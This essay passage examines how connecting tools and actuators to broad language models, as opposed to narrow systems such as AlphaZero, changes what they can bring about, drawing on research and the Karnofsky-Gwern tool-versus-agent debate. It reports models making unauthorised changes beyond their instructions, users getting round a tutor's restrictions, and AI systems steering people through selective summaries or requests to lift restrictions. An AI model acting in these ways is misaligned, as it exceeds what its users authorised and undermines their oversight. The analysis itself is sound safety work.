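Larger models also do more than users ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but changed something without authorisation in 15.2 per cent. They did worst when the request was ambiguous. For instance, a model asked to forward an email might pick one of two that matched the description and send it. The rate of unauthorised changes was 6.5 per cent in tasks where a change could spread, such as moving a meeting that outside partners attend. The study measured whether models stayed within their instructions, so an unauthorised change counted as a failure even if the model foresaw its effect and thought it helpful.

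Models don't reliably identify side effects afterwards either. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had models judge finished computer-use tasks and name the type of mistake. GPT-5.5 identified 77.7 per cent of critical mistakes but only 24.1 per cent of bad side effects, and no other model did better on side effects. Some judges may have detected the damage but put it in the wrong category, which counted as a miss.

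Side effects of physical actuators can also go undetected until long after the call. Yanguas-Gil gives the example of semiconductor manufacturing, where contamination can pass through several processing steps before anyone detects it. A model can't learn from a result it hasn't received, so predicting a call's effects in advance matters most for tools with the slowest feedback.

### What a model can do and what it has the means to do

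When the grower connects the vents, the model's weights stay the same, but it can now cool a greenhouse. Whether it has become more capable depends on what we mean by capability. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities from its available affordances. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours the system could potentially exhibit, and available affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that it has at the time. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which of its capabilities a system has the opportunity to express.

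In these terms, the vents give the model a new affordance without changing its absolute capabilities. The model already contained the knowledge that frost kills tomatoes, but it had no way to act on it. A test before release can therefore underestimate what a model will bring about later if the testers don't give it the tools it will eventually have.

Apollo Research recommends auditing proposals to change an AI system's affordances. That would work fairly well for single-purpose tools, since somebody has to add each one. It is harder with a browser, because an auditor could approve the browser in March and the grower could buy internet-connected fertiliser pumps in June without proposing any change to the AI system.

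Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a number on what tools and similar additions are worth. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. If `f(C)` is the score of a model trained with computing power `C`, and the model scores `s` with the addition, then

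```
compute-equivalent gain = C' / C,   where f(C') = s
```

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed additions to trained models and found that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. These figures are not estimates for zero-shot tool use, because tools were only one of five types of addition, alongside methods such as better prompting, and some of the gains required fine-tuning, as with a model fine-tuned to use a web browser. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one per cent as much as the original training, but it still changed the weights.

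The measure also suits some tools better than others. A calculator or a search engine helps a model reach answers that it might have reached alone after a larger training run, so we can ask how much training the tool replaces. There may be no amount of training that can substitute for an actuator, because a model with no connection to the greenhouse can't open the vents, however much computing power a developer uses to train it.

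## Why a narrow system gains less from the same tool

Once the grower connects a broad model to the vents, the model can act on what it already knows about frost and tomatoes. The contrast premise is that a narrow system would gain much less from the same vents. A chess program seems like an obvious example, but it differs from a language model in two ways, so we can't tell from it which difference matters.

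### A chess program with a greenhouse vent

AlphaZero, a program from the research company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none of them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a chess position `s` and computes

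```
(p, v) = f(s)
```

where `p` gives a probability for every possible move and `v` estimates the result of the game. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead, relying on the rules of chess, which the programmers supplied.

If the grower tries to connect `set_vent` to AlphaZero, the program has no output that could control a vent. It produces 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 move probabilities, one for each combination of a starting square and a type of move. Of the 73 types, 56 are moves in a straight or diagonal line, eight are knight moves, and nine promote a pawn to a piece other than a queen.

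AlphaZero can't read the vent's description either. Its input is 119 grids of 64 squares, and most of the grids show where the pieces stood in the last eight positions. An engineer could turn the description into numbers and put them in these grids, but the program would still process them as a chess position.

Even if an engineer solved both of these problems, AlphaZero would have no representation of plants or heat, because nothing in the 44 million games it learned from depended on either. What it learned doesn't even carry over to other board games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the input and output layers differ for each game.

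The engineer could get round the missing output by wiring the vents to a chess move. Say the vents in bay 3 open whenever AlphaZero moves a piece from e2 to e4. The vents would then open at the start of many games, and again if a rook later made the same move, because both moves use the same output. This would cool the tomatoes on a hot day and might kill them on a frosty night. But AlphaZero would choose the move only for its value in the game:

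```
chess program:   P(e2 to e4 | board, hot day) = P(e2 to e4 | board, frosty night)

language model:  P(open vents | request, hot day) ≠ P(open vents | request, frosty night)
```

The inequality assumes that the language model has a thermometer reading or a forecast in its context. If the engineer reversed the wiring, so that the move closed the vents, AlphaZero would play as before. A language model given a corrected description should change its calls, although models sometimes keep making the old ones.

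A workable test of whether a system aims at an effect through an actuator is to change what the actuator does, tell the system about the change in whatever form it can take, and see whether its choices change. The chess program fails this test because it can't take that information in any form.

### Separating the interface from the knowledge

A language model has a text interface and broad knowledge, while AlphaZero has neither. To find out what broad knowledge contributes, we also need to consider systems that have only one of the two.

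| | Reads descriptions and writes calls | Has only fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | An ordinary language model can use the vents for many purposes as soon as it has the description. | A broadly trained model that outputs one of ten labels has the relevant knowledge, but can't move the vents until somebody connects a label. |
| Narrow knowledge | A language model trained only on chess writing might write valid calls, but would rarely have a good reason for them. | A chess program can't address the vents. If somebody wires them to a move, they open for reasons that have nothing to do with the greenhouse. |

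Suppose developers pretrain a language model of the usual design only on chess books, tournament reports and annotated games. They also train it to call a few chess tools, such as a database of openings, to give it practice with the form of a tool call. Then the grower gives it the vent description and asks for some air in bay 3.

In chess writing, giving the king air means moving a pawn so that the king has an escape square, so the request would bring up the wrong associations. The model could probably still copy `set_vent` and the bay number from its context, and might even work out that "halfway" means 50. But if the grower asked whether to leave the vents open on a clear night in March, the model would have almost no basis for an answer, because it wouldn't know what the vents are for.

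Real chess writing isn't only about chess. A tournament report may mention a stuffy hall and a player who wanted a window open, so a model trained on enough of these reports would also learn a little about air. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and researchers running a real experiment would need to filter the text carefully.

In the opposite case, a developer takes a broadly pretrained model and replaces its text output with ten labels for sorting the grower's emails, such as "order" and "complaint". The model has read about frost and tomatoes, but it can't act on that knowledge because no label is connected to the vents. If somebody secretly wired the "complaint" label to the vents, they would open whenever a customer complained, which is no more purposeful than opening them after a chess move.

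The result could be quite different if the developer made the labels stand for ten vent positions and explained this in the model's input. Ten positions are plenty for a vent, and the model could then use its knowledge of frost to pick one, provided its training as a sorter hadn't ruined its ability to follow instructions.

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes a more direct way to connect knowledge to outputs that aren't text. The method adds new actions to a language model's output layer and sets their starting weights so that

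```
P(choose action a) ≈ P(write the description of a)
```

If the description is a single token, the developer can copy that token's weights. An output described as "ventilate" would then start out about as likely as the word "ventilate" in the same context, so it would benefit from whatever the model had learned about when to ventilate. A model can evidently use broad knowledge to control an actuator without writing a call. But someone has to change the model to set this up, whereas anyone can add a text description to a finished model.

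A small set of outputs also restricts a model less than it seems to. Two labels in a row can form 100 combinations, more than enough to represent every letter of the alphabet, so the email sorter could in principle write again if another program read its labels in pairs. How much the ten labels restrict the model therefore depends on what other people connect to its output.

Let `U` be the share of tasks with a new actuator on which a system achieves the intended effect. The table then gives three comparisons:

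```
usual comparison     =  U(text, broad) - U(fixed, narrow)

effect of breadth    =  U(text, broad) - U(text, narrow)

effect of interface  =  U(text, broad) - U(fixed, broad)
```

If a system needs both broad knowledge and a suitable interface, each will have a large effect, and the gain can't be divided between them. The contrast premise depends on the effect of breadth, which can't be measured by comparing a language model with AlphaZero. The pretraining experiment proposed earlier, with one model trained on broad text and another on only code and manuals, would come much closer to measuring it.

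### How much the text interface contributes

Robotics provides some evidence that the text interface explains most of a pretrained model's advantage over a narrow system. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a broadly pretrained vision-language model to control robot arms. Earlier models of this kind usually learned movements as arbitrary codes, and rarely worked on a new robot even if only the gripper or a camera position had changed. Zha and colleagues instead described each movement in words during training, such as "move forward 5 cm".

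The model succeeded in over 50 per cent of attempts, on average, with robots that weren't in its training data, about twice the success rate of the strongest earlier models. Its design differs from that of π0.5, one of those earlier models, only in how training represents movements to the vision-language model. So changing the representation made a large difference, even though π0.5 already had broad pretraining.

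*VLA-0* (2025) provides similar evidence. It trains a vision-language model to write robot movements as whole numbers separated by spaces, without changing the model's vocabulary or layers. The resulting model outperformed several well-known robot models that had been pretrained on large amounts of action data. Keeping a model's existing interface may therefore help more than extensive training.

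These are good reasons to take the interface seriously, but both projects started from broadly pretrained models. They compare systems in the top row of the table, so they can't show how well a narrow model would do with the same interface.

LAP's design also makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the words alone. While the robot is running, a smaller component produces the movements directly as numbers, 25 times a second, and the model writes no words. The words affected only what the model learned in training, and Zha and colleagues think they helped because they were close to what it had seen in pretraining. If so, the text interface matters largely because it connects to knowledge the model already had. Confirming this would require repeating the training with a model that had no broad pretraining.

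### Narrow systems that can use new actions

A more damaging objection is that some narrow systems do use new actions, without any further training. Fairy-Stockfish, a chess engine for unusual versions of the game, can load new rules from a short text file while it is running. Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants* gives an example that replaces the bishops with archbishops, which can move like a bishop or a knight:

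```
[ourtestvariant:chess]
archbishop = a
bishop = -
promotionPieceTypes = nrqa
startFen = rnaqkanr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNAQKANR w KQkq - 0 1
```

With this file, the engine can immediately play with archbishops. This resembles zero-shot tool use, since the engine reads a description of a new action and uses the action for a purpose. The file never explains how an archbishop moves, however. The engine can use the word because its program already defines the piece, just as a language model can use "tomato" because of what it learned in pretraining. Fairy-Stockfish has no definition of a vent, so it couldn't use a tool described with that word.

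General game players accept a much wider range of descriptions. According to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026), they have to interpret the rules of a new game at runtime and learn to play it competently. Since 2005, many researchers have written these rules in Stanford University's Game Description Language, a logical notation for turn-based games without chance or hidden information. A determined grower could describe the greenhouse as a game for one player, with rules that amount to:

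```
the bay is cooler next hour    if the vents are open and the outside air is cooler
the tomatoes are dead          if the bay is below freezing
the player wins                if the tomatoes are alive at the end of the season
```

A good general game player might then work the vents very well, at least if the weather followed a known schedule. But it would need rules for everything that matters. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) explains that the rule language has no predefined functions, so users must define even arithmetic from scratch. The grower would have to define "below" before writing a rule for temperatures below freezing.

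The game-playing program uses only what is in the rules, so it would play exactly as well if the grower replaced "tomatoes" with `x17` throughout. After the same change, a language model could no longer use most of what it had learned about the problem. The program can read descriptions, but whoever writes them has to provide the knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining.

Written rules aren't the only way to provide it. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed set of actions and needs expensive retraining when the set changes. Their alternative is to record how each tool behaves, for example in videos of it interacting with various objects. One neural network condenses the recordings of tool `i` into a representation `c_i`. Another gives the tool a score `f(c_i, s)`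 for the present situation `s`, and the agent then picks from the available tools with probability

```
P(tool i | s) = exp(f(c_i, s)) / Σ exp(f(c_j, s))
```

where the sum covers every available tool `j`. No tool has a permanent place in the output layer, so the agent can consider a new one as soon as it has the recordings. Jain and colleagues tested this on physics puzzles in which the agent had to choose and place tools it hadn't trained with, and report that it could use them to solve the puzzles. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) attempts the same with fewer recordings.

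So a narrow system can use an action that wasn't in its training too, if somebody supplies an accurate model of the action's effects, either as rules or as recordings. In the notation used for the vent, this model is `P(s' | s, a)`, the probability of each result of each action. A broad model has already learned much of this in pretraining for a huge range of actuators, including many that nobody had in mind when collecting the text.

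A broad model can use an actuator for more purposes without preparation than a narrow system can, but it may well be worse at any particular one. An ordinary thermostat connected to the vents would probably hold a steady temperature better than a language model that checks in every ten minutes, and an engineer can set one up in an afternoon. But the thermostat won't close the vents when a storm warning arrives by email, whereas a language model might.

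### Systems that keep learning

A narrow system may also learn for itself what an actuator does. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) examined nine changes to the rules of chess. In one, Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, not just from their starting squares. AlphaZero's 2017 output grid already had a place for moving a piece two squares forward from b4, so a pawn could make this move without a new output, but AlphaZero had no experience of when the move is useful.

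Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version, for a million training steps. The resulting programs used the new moves in a large percentage of games, often several times in a game. Nobody told them what the moves were good for. (Training from scratch was the researchers' choice, so the results don't show that an existing copy would have failed to use the new moves.)

AlphaZero could learn this way because it had an exact simulation of the game and a clear result at the end. Its original chess training took nine hours. If each trial with a real vent took ten minutes, 44 million trials would take more than 800 years. A vent is far simpler than chess, so a learning system might need only a few days to discover that opening it cools the bay. But it would have to lose some tomatoes to discover what frost does to them, and it would need an input that recorded the loss.

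A learning system can even exploit an effect that it doesn't represent. Suppose a chess program learns from games against visitors to the greenhouse, with the vents still wired to the move from e2 to e4. If the cold draught makes visitors play badly, the program will win more games after that move and gradually play it more often. If the engineer then reversed the wiring, the program would adjust only after many more games.

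The premise that a narrow system gains less from the same tool needs the qualifier "without further training". The qualified premise fits AlphaZero well, because the program's weights stay fixed after training, but it doesn't fit a narrow system that keeps training after someone connects the actuator.

### Narrow jobs and narrow knowledge

Many language models are used for very limited tasks. A company may build a chess tutor by instructing a language model to discuss only chess, and customers may never see it do anything else. In that role, the tutor is a narrow system.

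The tutor still has the same broad knowledge. If somebody gives it the vent description and asks it to protect the tomatoes, it has everything it needs. It may decline because its instructions limit it to chess, but those instructions are easy to change, and a user may find a way around them. AlphaZero could not help even if its developers removed every restriction. To judge what a system might do with a new actuator, we should look at how its developers trained it, because we can infer very little from its job.

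Further training on a single job could in principle narrow a model's knowledge as well. But training a model to discuss only chess may just teach it not to mention other subjects, and showing that it had lost its knowledge of them would take careful testing.

### Two limits on harm

The distinction between broad and narrow systems affects which safety arguments still hold after somebody adds an actuator. Let `A` be a system's action space, `R(A)` the set of effects that some sequence of those actions could cause, and `K` the set of effects that the system can predict well enough to choose actions that cause them. Then

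```
effects it can bring about on purpose  =  R(A) ∩ K

effects that a new actuator adds       =  (R(A') - R(A)) ∩ K
```

where `A'` is the action space with the new actuator in it. For AlphaZero, `K` contains results on a chessboard, so the vents add nothing to what it can do on purpose. For a broad model, `K` already contains most of what vents are good for. This is a simplification, because prediction is a matter of degree and broad models often miss local side effects, as Gupta and colleagues found in their simulated company.

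A chess program can't deliberately ruin a crop because it has no connection to the greenhouse and no knowledge of crops. If the grower connects it, it still lacks the knowledge. Of the two, a broad model lacks only the connection, which it gains when somebody adds the actuator. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training affects a model's behavior but not its abilities, and it has to work with actuators the developers have never seen.

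Ignorance helps prevent harm mainly when the harm requires several correct steps. If a plan has six steps with ten options at each, a system that chooses at random will complete it about once in a million attempts, while a system that understands the plan might complete it on the first. Ignorance offers much less protection against accidents. A chess program wired to greenhouse vents could freeze the tomatoes on the first cold night, and its ignorance would make this more likely.

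The same issue came up in a debate about AI safety that started before language models could use tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, in 2012. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky distinguished between "tool" AI and "agent" AI. By "tool" he meant an AI system that only gives information, which is different from a function that a model calls. Both kinds of system begin by calculating which action would best achieve some goal:

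```
tool AI:   calculate the best action A, then describe A to the user

agent AI:  calculate the best action A, then carry out A
```

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He argued that programmers could usually separate working out an action from carrying it out, and leave out the second step. A very capable system would then be useful and much safer, because people would decide what to do with its suggestions.

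Tool calling supports Karnofsky's point that the steps can be separated. A model's call to `set_vent` has no effect until the application runs it, so the application determines whether the model is advising or acting. But someone else can add the missing step later without changing the model. The protection he described comes entirely from the action space, and it lasts only as long as everyone who can connect an actuator chooses not to.

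One later reply came from the essayist Gwern, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would have strong reasons to make that connection. (The title is figurative, since the pressure comes from users and competition.) One reason is speed. If human approval takes up a share `h` of the time each decision needs, then however fast the AI becomes,

```
maximum speed-up = 1 / h
```

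If `h` is one half, the process can run at most twice as fast. A grower who must approve every vent adjustment may feel the same pressure on a busy day and turn the approvals off. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools because they could choose what to learn from, but the point about action spaces doesn't depend on that.

The rapid adoption of MCP fits his economic prediction fairly well. Software firms have connected language models to large numbers of actuators because that makes the models more useful. Karnofsky did allow developers to give a system more autonomy gradually, but only in how it collects data, and to drop particular steps of human review once that process had clearly worked as intended. A grower could extend the same approach to vents and pumps, but a browser would undermine both this approach and the audits that Apollo Research recommends.

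A system can also get around this limit by acting through people. Gwern pointed out that drivers who follow Google Maps become "appendages" of the system and change the traffic, although the software controls no cars. Similarly, a language model with no tools can get a vent opened by advising the grower to open it. The model has less control than it would with an actuator, because the grower can refuse bad advice. But Gwern expected people to check a system's answers less as they came to trust it, and a summary can leave out a drawback that would have changed the grower's mind.

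A chess program can have human helpers too, such as an operator who moves its pieces at a tournament. But even an operator who followed its output completely would only move chess pieces, because the output can't express anything else. A broad model can produce a request for anything it can describe, including a new connection or the removal of a restriction. The more willing people are to carry out its requests, the less its formal list of tools shows what it can bring about.

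The grower can still put some limits in the executable, where they work regardless of what the model has learned. A vent program that keeps the vents closed on freezing nights will protect the tomatoes from mistaken calls as well as malicious ones. But the grower has to anticipate frost and every other danger that matters.
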